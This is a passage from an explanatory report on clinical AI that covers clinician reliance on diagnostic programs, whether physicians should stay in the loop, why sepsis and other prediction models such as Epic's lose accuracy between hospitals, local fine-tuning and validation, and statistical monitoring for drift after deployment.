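Doctors can also trust a program too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it must have missed or rejected much of its good advice.

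*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used, in their daily work, a program that detects bleeding inside the skull. Only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable. Doctors who see frequent false alarms learn to dismiss a program, even when it is right.

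However, doctors' stated trust in AI may not predict what they do. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians treated fictional patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of what they thought of AI in general or of this system's reliability. Their treatment decisions produced evidence that seemed to confirm the wrong classification.

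Hospitals can protect a doctor's independent opinion by asking for it before showing the program's answer. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* used this order in 1,300 readings of ear images. After seeing the program's answer, clinicians corrected 384 wrong first diagnoses and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46, the program's answer matched the correct first diagnosis, so the program could have led clinicians away from a right answer at most 13 times.

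The clinicians rejected the program's advice in 104 of the 499 readings where its diagnosis differed from theirs, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those 104. Much of the benefit came from the program's high accuracy. The study had no group that saw the program's answer first, so it can't show how much it helped for clinicians to make their own diagnosis first.

### Written cases and hospital wards

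Most of these experiments used written cases in which the program was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the recommendations, and Dratsch and colleagues in 30% of the later ones. If a real program is wrong once in 50 patients, its users have much less reason to stay alert, and they could become complacent and miss a larger share of its errors. AuntMinnie reports that, according to an editorial published with Jabbour's study, time pressure on clinicians is likely to make the problem worse.

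But doctors on a ward, unlike those taking an online survey, can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, and a patient who gets worse on the wrong treatment may prompt a second look. People taking the survey also know that a careless answer won't harm a patient.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a test somewhat closer to practice. Doctors held spoken consultations with simulated patients while a program suggested diagnoses, so the advice arrived while they were still gathering information and forming their own opinions. The researchers report a sign of over-reliance here too, although no real patient was involved.

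Ud Din and colleagues found only one study that tested explanations during live care. In that study, 45 emergency physicians saw a program's predictions with heatmaps while treating patients, but did not change their diagnoses. A program can't mislead doctors who ignore it, but it doesn't help their patients either. The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead competent doctors, but its effect on real patients could be larger or smaller than the published figures.

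### Should hospitals rely on the clinician in the loop?

Doctors' organisations generally want a physician to make the final decision. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. A practical reason to involve doctors is that they can see things at the bedside that never reached the program, such as a patient who looks well despite an alarming score. They may therefore catch a fault in the data feed that any second program would miss.

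Critics reply that doctors cannot reliably do what hospitals are asking. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, while the program marks it as probably cancerous. Accepting the program's answer could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. But rejecting it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking blame if the program was right, so even a doctor who notices the error has a reason to accept the program's answer.

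In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) call this kind of oversight "symbolic reassurance". They point out that clinicians in many poorer countries have too many patients for constant review to be realistic. They want hospitals and developers to take more of the responsibility, and communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems.

Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla went further in August 2026, arguing in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that a doctor's review may make a good program's results worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out their evidence, which includes an analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining people and AI improved the results on tasks where people were better than AI, but produced worse results than AI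 alone on tasks where AI was better.

The arithmetic is simple. Let e be the share of cases the program gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the doctor corrects, and s the share of the program's right answers that the doctor changes to wrong ones. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × s.

Suppose doctors correct half of the program's errors and spoil 2% of its right answers.

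| Program's errors per 1,000 cases | Corrected by doctors | Right answers spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| 50 | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

With these invented rates, a doctor's review stops helping once the program is wrong in fewer than about 4% of cases. But the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, and review may still be worthwhile even if it leads to several unnecessary scans for each death it prevents.

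Clinicians can also reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, yet GPT-4 alone was more accurate than they were. They must often have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases and that physicians still match or beat AI in some studies. Two of the four also have money at stake, as Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that AI alone can beat doctors who use it on complex reasoning tasks, but warns that such tests do not reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

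Their argument is strongest for narrow tasks on which a hospital has shown, with its own patients and a sound reference standard, that the program is better than its doctors. Few hospitals have that evidence, and removing the doctor without it would remove the one check that doesn't depend on the program's inputs being right. Keeping the doctor is therefore reasonable, even though a hospital can't reasonably count on the doctor to catch most errors.

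A hospital can measure how well its own review works. Staff record the doctor's diagnosis before the program's answer appears, then store it with that answer and the final diagnosis. They compare all three with the reference standard to calculate c and s for their own doctors. This takes extra time for each patient, so a hospital might do it for a few weeks or for a random sample of cases. It won't work for a program that sets the order in which doctors read scans, because the order reveals the program's output before the doctor makes a diagnosis.

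## Why can a program that works in one hospital fail in another?

A test shows how well a program, or the doctors who review its answers, did in the hospital where it took place. Another hospital may have different patients, scanners, records and habits, and any of these can change the result. External validation, which means testing a program on patients from a place that did not supply its training data, measures how much these differences affect the result.

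Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, argue that hospitals should normally expect a program to do worse in a new place. One cause that developers can prevent is overfitting, in which a program relies on patterns that occurred in its training data by chance. An overfitted program does badly on any new patients, including those of the hospital that trained it, so its developers can detect the problem there. Differences between hospitals remain even if the developers made no mistakes.

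### Early diagnostic programs

Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, according to Lasko and colleagues. It used naive Bayes, which starts with the odds that a patient has a disease and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each finding. The ratio is the share of patients with the disease who have the finding, divided by the share of patients without the disease who have it.

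Suppose a quarter of patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis, so the odds are 1 to 3. If the pain has moved to the lower right side in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 10% of those without it, the likelihood ratio is 6. This finding raises the odds to 6 to 3, a probability of 67%. At a second hospital, doctors might record it in 30% of patients without appendicitis, perhaps because they ask about it differently. The ratio there is 2 and the probability is 40%, but a program brought from the first hospital would still give 67%.

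Warner's model failed on data from elsewhere. Bruce and Yarnall then used data from three sites, found similar failures, and blamed differences between the sites. About twenty years after Warner, Tim de Dombal, who had led the work on a well-known program for abdominal pain at Leeds in the 1970s, doubted that anyone could build a diagnostic program from one site's data that would work at others. He pointed to large surveys that had found dramatic differences between places in the prevalence of diseases and in how patients with them presented.

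Modern programs are in one respect more exposed to this problem, because they can use far more complicated patterns than Warner's model could, so more of what they use may be specific to one hospital.

### Different patients

Sepsis is harder for a program to detect in an intensive care unit, where nearly every patient has abnormal results, than in an emergency department, where patients vary more. Dutta and colleagues found that Epic's second sepsis model predicted sepsis within the next eight hours with an AUROC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital with sicker patients should therefore expect a lower AUROC, even if nothing is wrong with the software.

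Sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold change too. Tuttle and colleagues used one alert threshold for all patients at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Specificity was 99.2% in patients under 34 and 67.8% in those over 69. With 1,000 patients without sepsis in each group, there would be 8 false alerts in the younger group and 322 in the older one. A hospital that mostly treats old people could therefore find the same threshold unusable.

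The first Epic Sepsis Model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The study covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine American hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.54 in one of these hospitals, where 12.0% of encounters involved sepsis, and 0.72 in another, where 4.0% did.

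*Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* found that models generally did worse when moved to another hospital, and that adjusting for differences between the hospitals' patients helped little. Models from two of the hospitals did reasonably well at a third, apparently because readmissions were easier to predict among its patients. A good result at one new hospital is therefore weak evidence that a program will work at another.

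### Disease frequency

If a disease is rarer in the new hospital but otherwise looks the same, the AUROC, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The PPV falls, because there are fewer true alerts for each false one. Calibration also worsens, because the program still predicts the higher risks that suited the old hospital.

A difference in how common the disease is is the easiest to correct, at least in a simple model such as a logistic regression. Staff multiply each patient's predicted odds by the odds of the disease in the new hospital divided by the odds in the old one. If 4% of patients had the disease in the old hospital and 2% have it in the new one, the multiplier is about 0.49. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% has odds of 0.25, which the correction lowers to 0.12, or a risk of about 11%.

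The correction for disease frequency repairs calibration, but it can't raise the PPV because it leaves patients ranked by risk in the same order. It also assumes that only the frequency has changed. Among the nine hospitals that used the first Epic model, those with more sepsis also had sicker patients, so the AUROC changed too.

### Equipment and record coding

Suppose a new hospital's analyser gives lactate results that are 10% higher than the old one's. The program still ranks patients in roughly the same order, so the AUROC barely changes. But its predicted risks are too high, so more patients cross the alert threshold, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. If the results were too low instead, the program would miss cases. The hip-fracture detector from Adelaide showed this second pattern at Stanford, whatever the cause. Its AUROC was still 0.98, but it missed a quarter of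 the fractures.

Differences in equipment do more damage if the program uses the equipment as a shortcut. Lasko and colleagues point out that a powerful model can learn to infer a patient's condition from which machine took an X-ray, or from whether a laboratory ran a test at the weekend. In the new hospital, that machine may be in a different department, where its use is unrelated to how ill the patient is. The program then ranks patients less accurately, and its AUROC falls.

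Differences in coding can prevent a program from detecting information in a patient's record. *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model* describes a model that predicts sudden kidney injury. One of its inputs was vancomycin, an antibiotic that can harm the kidneys. All six sites in the study used different sets of codes for the injectable form, and only the training site's codes gave the model a strong enough signal. At the other sites, a patient on the drug could look like one who had never received it, which would make the score too low and reduce sensitivity.

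The six sites had already converted their records to a common format. The format standardised how they stored a drug or a test, but each site still chose its own codes. The important input for glucose was a laboratory measurement at one site and a reading from an automated test strip at another. Buying the same record system as the original hospital therefore does not guarantee that a program will receive the same data.

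### Treatment habits and workflow

A program trained on past patients bases its predictions on what happened to them under the care they received. In 1997, researchers built a model to predict which hospital patients with pneumonia would die. A later evaluation showed that patients with asthma appeared to have a lower risk of dying. They had survived more often because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care.

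Lasko and colleagues think the model correctly estimated patients' risk of death with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know who could safely go home. The usual care also differs between hospitals. If another hospital treated patients with asthma on an ordinary ward, the model's estimates of their risk could be dangerously low. The model would then be poorly calibrated for that group, and its AUROC would also fall if it ranked very ill patients below healthier ones.

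A hospital's habits can change the outcome that a program predicts. The model in *Prolonged Length of Stay After Lung Resection* predicted which patients would stay in hospital more than four days after lung surgery, but it was less accurate at another hospital. Length of stay depends partly on the hospital's discharge rules, its use of chest drains and the help a patient has at home. The two hospitals also differed in their mix of operations and their blood-pressure data, and the researchers could not tell how much of the loss in accuracy each difference had caused.

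A hospital's workflow determines when information reaches the program. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second sepsis model's scores during a patient's first hour unless the result of a routine laboratory test, the complete blood count, is available. Some hospitals get this result faster than others. In the study by Wong and colleagues, 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory began in the first hour with no blood count available, compared with 30.1% at Michigan.

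Wong and colleagues excluded these patients, so the 60% sensitivity they reported applies only to the remaining patients. If the excluded patients are counted as missed, the program detected 0.60 × (1 − 0.301), or about 42%, of sepsis cases at Michigan and about 54% at Emory. Speeding up laboratory work might therefore help hospitals find more patients than improving the program would.

Hospital staff also differ in what they write down and when. *Transporting an Artificial Intelligence Model to Predict Emergency Cesarean Delivery* describes moving models between two maternity hospitals. The predictions depended heavily on each hospital's recording practices and protocols, and the transfer succeeded only after the researchers adjusted for these. They concluded that a hospital with little data could benefit from a larger one's work.

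### The second Epic Sepsis Model in four health systems

A February 2026 study by Wong and colleagues shows how much one product's results can vary between hospitals. It covered 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare and MetroHealth, a public hospital in Cleveland that treats many poor patients. At each site, the researchers found the threshold at which the product caught 60% of sepsis cases and calculated the other measures at that threshold.

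| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

Anyone can check the published PPVs against the other rows. The table below does this for 1,000 encounters at each of two sites.

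| | Michigan | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|
| With sepsis | 41 | 18 |
| Correct alerts (60% of these) | 24.6 | 10.8 |
| Without sepsis | 959 | 982 |
| False alerts (17% or 4% of these) | 163.0 | 39.3 |
| Recalculated PPV | 13.1% | 21.6% |
| Published PPV | 13% | 20% |

The small gap for MetroHealth comes from rounding. A specificity published as 96% could be anything from 95.5% to 96.5%, which gives a PPV between 19.6% and 23.9%. The result also depends on which frequency of sepsis is used. Before the exclusions, 5.9% of Michigan's encounters involved sepsis, which would give a PPV of 18%, well above the published one.

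MetroHealth had less than half as much sepsis as Michigan, which should have lowered its PPV, but its much higher specificity more than made up for this. With Michigan's specificity, MetroHealth's PPV would have been about 6%. A hospital therefore can't predict its PPV from its own sepsis rate and another hospital's specificity.

The AUROC was higher at the two sites where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department. Wong and colleagues suggest that the program is better at finding infections patients arrive with than the more complicated ones they develop in hospital. Michigan and OHSU supplied data only from large specialist centres, where patients were more complex and stayed longer. These explanations are plausible, but the differences occurred together, and four sites are too few to separate their effects.

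The second version did better than the first at every site, on every measure and at every threshold. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. When the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the second version's AUROC was 0.80 to 0.90. In a similar test at Michigan, the first version had ranked patients no better than chance.

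Epic told the researchers that the AUROC had been 0.83 to 0.86 at its own three test sites. Michigan's result was just below that range, OHSU's was within it and the other two results were above it.

One weakness of the study is that doctors could see the second version's alerts. An alert might have prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the researchers' definition of sepsis, and so helped make its own prediction correct. Wong and colleagues reply that sepsis rates did not change after the switch to the second version and that all four sites had already been using alerts from the first.

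Even with the good results, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours.

### What local fine-tuning changes

All four health systems had adjusted, or fine-tuned, the second version on data from their own past patients. Epic sets the design, inputs and training settings, and the hospital supplies the data. Mass General Brigham, the health system that Dutta and colleagues studied, used about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023.

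Hospitals that do this run slightly different programs under the same product name. A score of 30 at Emory and a score of 30 at Michigan come from different trees, and neither means a 30% risk. This probably accounts for part of the gap between the thresholds of 14 and 37. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold, while Emory would have caught more cases with Michigan's but raised more false alerts.

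Evidence from one hospital therefore applies only partly to another. A fault in the shared design, such as unreliable scores before the first blood count, is likely to affect every hospital that uses the program. A threshold, a PPV or an error rate for one group of patients applies only to the version it came from. Emory's results should make another hospital more willing to try the program, but that hospital should still run its own test.

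Fine-tuning may also make a program more specific to one hospital. Lasko and colleagues report that adding a new site's data to the training often restores a program's performance there, but performance then drops to nearly random at a third site. A hospital shouldn't pass its fine-tuned version to a neighbour based only on its own results.

It is unclear how much fine-tuning improved Epic's program. Tuttle and colleagues tested the standard version, without fine-tuning, and found an AUROC of 0.86 using each patient's highest score. That is within the range for the four fine-tuned versions and slightly below the 0.89 at Mass General Brigham, but these hospitals had different patients. None of the three studies ran the standard and fine-tuned versions on the same patients. Comparing the program's first version with its second doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning either, because the second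 also had a new design.

In the kidney study, refitting the models on local data generally made them more accurate, so fine-tuning probably helps sepsis programs too. A hospital could test this by silently running the original and fine-tuned versions on the same patients, using only patients whose data weren't used in the fine-tuning.

Small hospitals will find fine-tuning harder. Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters, according to Patel and colleagues. At the rate Dutta and colleagues recorded, the two smallest hospitals at Mass General Brigham would together need about 17 months to collect that many. They can share a version trained across the whole health system, but it will mostly reflect the patients of the larger hospitals.

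### Epic's other tools

Patel and colleagues combined 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. For most of the tools, they could compare the average result with Epic's own result.

| Tool | Average AUROC | Lowest and highest result | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient getting worse | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 0.76–0.83 |
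| Unplanned return to hospital | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.73 |
| Death in the coming months | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointment | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.77 |

Epic's figures were higher in every row, and for sepsis, return to hospital and death, the confidence intervals did not overlap. Some of the lowest results came from unusual groups, such as people receiving antibiotics at home, for whom a general tool might be expected to do badly. But unfavourable studies may be less likely to be published, which would make the averages too high.

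The researchers estimated that at least 93% of the variation in AUROC for each tool came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. That percentage can be high even if the differences are small, because chance has little effect on the results of very large studies. The range of results is more useful to a hospital. The first sepsis model's results ranged from almost useless to moderately good.

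In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. It said the current sepsis model has built-in fine-tuning for differences between sites, and cited the study by Wong and colleagues as independent confirmation. It also said it already advises customers to test and adapt its tools locally.

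The reply is fair on sepsis, since all the review's sepsis results came from the first version. However, more than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025, so the review's figures apply directly to them. The study that Epic cites also found large differences between hospitals after fine-tuning.

Sepsis programs from other developers vary as much. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) combined 34 studies and found an average AUROC of 0.913, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. In a new setting, a comparable program's AUROC would probably fall between 0.660 and 0.983. A hospital that is about to buy a program should look at this wider range, because the confidence interval describes only the average, and the program's result at that hospital could be far from it.

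### Duke's Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Some programs transfer well. Duke University in North Carolina has used a neural network called Sepsis Watch since November 2018. Its AUROC was 0.88 and 0.94 in two tests at Duke. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) then tested it on the records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, and found an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.960.

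The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* concludes that performance varied little between the sites. The AUROC did vary little, but the preprint also shows what would happen at particular thresholds.

| Emergency department | AUROC | Sensitivity if the PPV is 20% | PPV if the sensitivity is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City Hospital | 0.919 | 76% | 24% |
| Barberton Hospital | 0.906 | 71% | 23% |
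| Green (no hospital attached) | 0.960 | 27% | 16% |
| Wadsworth (no hospital attached) | 0.928 | 61% | 20% |

The department in Green had the highest AUROC but by far the lowest sensitivity at a PPV of 20%. Sepsis may have been rarer there, so even a few false alerts outnumbered the true ones. Requiring a PPV of 20% instead of 16% there would have cut false alerts by about two-thirds, but it would also have lowered the sensitivity from 60% to 27%.

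The test favoured the program in several ways. It covered only the first 36 hours of each visit and left out patients who met the definition of sepsis within the first hour. It used a definition that the Duke team had developed earlier, which removed one common difference between hospitals. The program's developers helped run the test, and it used past records, so nobody at Summa had yet acted on an alert. Even so, Sepsis Watch kept a high AUROC several years later and in another state, without fine-tuning.

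### Moving a program to a new hospital

A hospital that wants to use a program from elsewhere can start by mapping its data. For each input, staff write down the code, unit and timing the program expects, then find the local equivalent. They also decide what a missing value means. At Mass General Brigham, staff took a missing oxygen record to mean the patient was breathing ordinary air, and left other gaps for the program to handle. The researchers also read 35 patients' records to check that their software was identifying sepsis correctly.

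Next, the hospital runs the program without showing its results to clinicians, and measures its performance separately for each site and type of ward. If performance drops, the pattern across sites and wards gives a clue to the cause.

| Result of the silent run | Possible cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Only the PPV is lower | The disease is rarer | The number of cases, and whether staff can handle the false alerts |
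| Sensitivity or specificity has changed, but the AUROC has not | Equipment, units or fine-tuning have shifted the scores | The input values and the threshold |
| The AUROC is lower everywhere | Codes don't match, or the program relied on a shortcut | The data mapping |
| The AUROC is lower on some wards | Patients there are sicker, or staff treat them differently | Results for each group of patients |
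| Many patients have no usable score in time | Tests are ordered or reported late | The time at which each result arrives |

Several of these causes may be present together, so staff should fix one, repeat the run and see what remains.

Then they reset the threshold. To catch 60% of cases, they list each sepsis patient's highest score from before the sepsis began, in descending order. With 100 such patients, the threshold is the 60th score on the list. They then count how many other patients reached that score and ask the ward's staff whether they could assess all those patients. Epic suggests a starting threshold of 25 for its second version. That threshold gave a sensitivity of 62% and a PPV of 14.5% at Tufts, but at Michigan it would have been too high to catch 60% of cases.

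A model can perform very badly at a new hospital if it keeps its old threshold. *Multi-environment evaluation and decision-level analysis of clinical prediction models under dataset shift* moved models for predicting death from one American intensive-care database to another without changing the threshold. One model detected only 2 of 33 deaths. Another detected 18 but also flagged 33 of the 77 survivors. A third had already performed badly at that threshold on patients from the first database, so the move doesn't fully explain its poor results.

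After setting the threshold, staff test the program again on patients who arrived later, using the settings it will have on the ward, including any rule for muting alerts. Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one so that staff are not interrupted repeatedly. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC across all scores fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They think early false alerts had muted later ones that would have come shortly before the sepsis began. A hospital that tested the program without muting and then switched muting on would not know about this loss.

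Finally, staff report any faults to the maker and to other hospitals that use the program. A useful report gives the program's version, whether the hospital fine-tuned it, the threshold, the data mapping and the steps that reproduce the fault. If another hospital tries the same steps and finds the same fault, the cause is probably in the shared design, and the maker has to correct it for everyone. If not, the first hospital should look again at its own data and fine-tuning. In Yakima, staff who suspected the Therac-25 had no such reports from other hospitals to compare with their own case.

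Often nobody has a clear duty to pass this information on. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for situations where responsibility for testing, monitoring and correcting medical AI is unclear or poorly carried out. Her cases include the first Epic Sepsis Model, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, and the use of AI in Thailand to screen people with diabetes for eye disease. A hospital can avoid some of this confusion by agreeing with the maker, before the silent run begins, on who will receive fault reports and who will warn the other users.

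## How can staff notice that the program has got worse since launch?

A program can become less accurate even if it stays in the same hospital, because the hospital changes. Staff replace scanners, different patients arrive and doctors adopt new habits. Such changes are called drift when they can alter the program's accuracy. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a monitoring plan for only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the FDA. Hospitals therefore often have to plan the monitoring themselves.

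### Four things to watch

| What staff watch | How they check it | When a fault shows up | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the program runs | Count its answers | Within days | Wrong answers from a program that runs normally |
| Whether its inputs have changed | Compare recent ages, test results or scanner settings with older ones | Days to weeks | A disease that now shows itself differently in a few patients |
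| Whether its answers have changed | Track the share of patients it flags | Days to weeks | New missed cases that new false alarms offset |
| Whether its answers are still correct | Compare them with a reference standard | Weeks to years | Rare failures |

Correctness takes the longest and costs the most to check, because someone has to find out what each patient really had. That can mean paying experts to read scans again, or waiting. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted breast cancers diagnosed up to 24 months after a clear mammogram. A hospital that did the same would need two years to learn how many cancers its program had missed this month.

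The quicker checks can all look normal while accuracy falls. The program in the earlier example flagged 120 of 1,000 patients and found 24 of the 40 who were ill. Suppose that a year later it again flags 120 of 1,000 but finds only 12 of the 40 who are ill. The program still runs, it flags the same share of patients, and its inputs look much the same because only the few ill patients have changed. But its sensitivity has fallen from 60% to 30%. Dolin and colleagues therefore want hospitals to use separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for losses of accuracy.

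### Control charts

A control chart helps staff judge whether a weekly figure has changed by more than chance would explain. To monitor a program's answers, they plot the share of patients it flags each week and draw limits at

p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n),

where p̄ is the usual share and n is the number of patients that week. If a program usually flags 12% of 400 scans, or 48, the limits are about 7.1% and 16.9%. Staff would investigate a week with 70 flagged scans (17.5%) but not one with 60 (15%).

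The limits widen when there are fewer patients. ELFT's *P Chart Formulas* (2017), a sheet from a British NHS trust, gives an example with about 95 cases a day, an average of 67% and limits of roughly 51% and 83%. A hospital with 50 scans a week and a usual share of 12% would have an upper limit of about 26%, so the share could double without setting off an alarm.

A slow change may never cross the limits. One common rule is to investigate after nine weeks in a row on the same side of the average, which happens by chance in about 0.4% of nine-week periods. Another method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up each week's difference from the usual figure. If the program flags 54 scans a week instead of the usual 48, every week stays within the limits, but after ten weeks the total reaches 60 scans.

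For inputs, staff usually compare a recent group of patients with an older one.

| Method | What it measures | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | The largest gap between two cumulative distributions | Patients' ages |
| Mann–Whitney U test | Whether values in one group tend to be higher | Thickness of CT slices |
| Chi-squared test | Whether the counts in each category differ | Share of scans from each scanner |
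| Jensen–Shannon divergence | How far apart two distributions are, with 0 meaning identical | Mix of scan types |

For example, if 50% of last year's patients and 35% of this month's were under 60, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap is at least 15 percentage points. With 200 patients in each group, a gap of about 14 points is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 in each group, a gap of about 2 points is significant, though a difference that small may not matter medically. Staff therefore need to decide in advance how large a change would worry them.

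### The Mayo Clinic's 17 algorithms

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it built, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs, take measurements or improve images rather than name a disease. Before the team began systematic monitoring in spring 2024, radiologists often had to report missing results.

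Every day, software emails IT staff about crashes and high memory use, and clinicians can report errors. Every week, the team looks at charts of run counts, failures and inputs. The software also raises an alert if a new scanner model appears or a setting falls outside its previous range. Once a year, the team reviews each algorithm, compares the scans that failed with those that succeeded, and asks users whether the algorithm still meets their needs.

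Staff can detect routing faults by counting how often an algorithm runs each week, but the count won't reveal wrong diagnoses. One algorithm, which processes MRI scans for tractography (mapping bundles of nerve fibres), normally ran about 29 times a week. A weekly email and a control chart then showed that its count had fallen to zero. The team asked the MRI technologists and learned that the description of an image series had changed. The routing rule still looked for the old description, so it had stopped sending scans to the algorithm. Staff ran the algorithm on request until the team updated the rule.

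In the yearly review, the team found out why an algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck kept crashing. Each report had seemed to describe a different fault, but when the team compared a year's scans, it found that most failures came from new photon-counting CT scanners. Their images were often too large or had slices that were too thin. Specialists typically took 44 minutes per case without the algorithm's outline, instead of 19 with it. The team stopped sending the algorithm such images and started work on a new model.

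For three algorithms, the clinic also keeps the outlines that specialists correct by hand. The team can compare these with the program's originals using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. The comparison provides evidence of accuracy from routine work, but specialists who start from the program's outline may leave some of its errors uncorrected.

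### Does an alarm mean that accuracy has fallen?

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested monitors on two neural networks that read chest X-rays. They altered 2,000 images in 30 ways, such as blurring, rotating or brightening. One monitor compared the networks' internal summaries of the altered images with those of ordinary X-rays, and another compared the networks' scores for five conditions. The first raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the second in 52%.

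The researchers then changed the internal summaries in a way that left every score the same. The first monitor raised an alarm in all six tests, and the second raised none. The alarms were correct because the summaries had changed, but no patient would have received a different answer.

The second monitor raised no alarm in about half of the image tests, but it may not have missed harm in all of them, since calibration improved in 22 of the 60 tests. No single signal was best at predicting every kind of harm. A shift in the average predicted probability was a good guide to errors in the size of the predicted risks but a poor guide to falls in the AUROC. A measure based on the internal summaries was better at predicting those falls. The two networks were fairly weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but two better ones gave a similar pattern.

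A hospital that waits for accuracy to fall may learn late that its patients have changed. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* used the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural test and found that a program's accuracy was a poor guide to whether the chest X-rays it was given had changed.

### Version labels and rollback in PACS-AI

PACS-AI is free software for running imaging programs on a hospital's own computers. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues report in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) that six Canadian hospitals have installed it. Every version of a program has a label that lists its intended patients, its accuracy overall and for each group, its known failures and the date it was last validated. Clinicians can't see a program's results until the program has a label and has passed a silent run.

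The platform records the program's version with every answer, so staff can see whether a change in the answers began with an update. If monitoring shows, for example, that accuracy has become too uneven between groups of patients, the program goes back to silent running for revalidation. If the problem remains, the hospital returns to an earlier version (a rollback). This works well for a faulty update, but if a new scanner caused the problem, the earlier version may do just as badly.

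Clinicians can also rate each result. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 78% of 638 ratings over 13 weeks were positive, and 41 of the 140 negative ratings reported a missed finding. But the ratings covered only 15% of the results, and clinicians looked more often at cases the program had flagged or that they disagreed with. Kadoury and colleagues therefore warn against treating the approval rate as an estimate of accuracy.

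### The FAMOS simulation

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a system that monitors programs at several hospitals. Each hospital processes its own data and shares only summaries. The researchers, some of whom work for the company behind the system, fed it 1,462 old chest X-rays from two NHS trusts and the answers of two commercial programs. No patient's care depended on the results.

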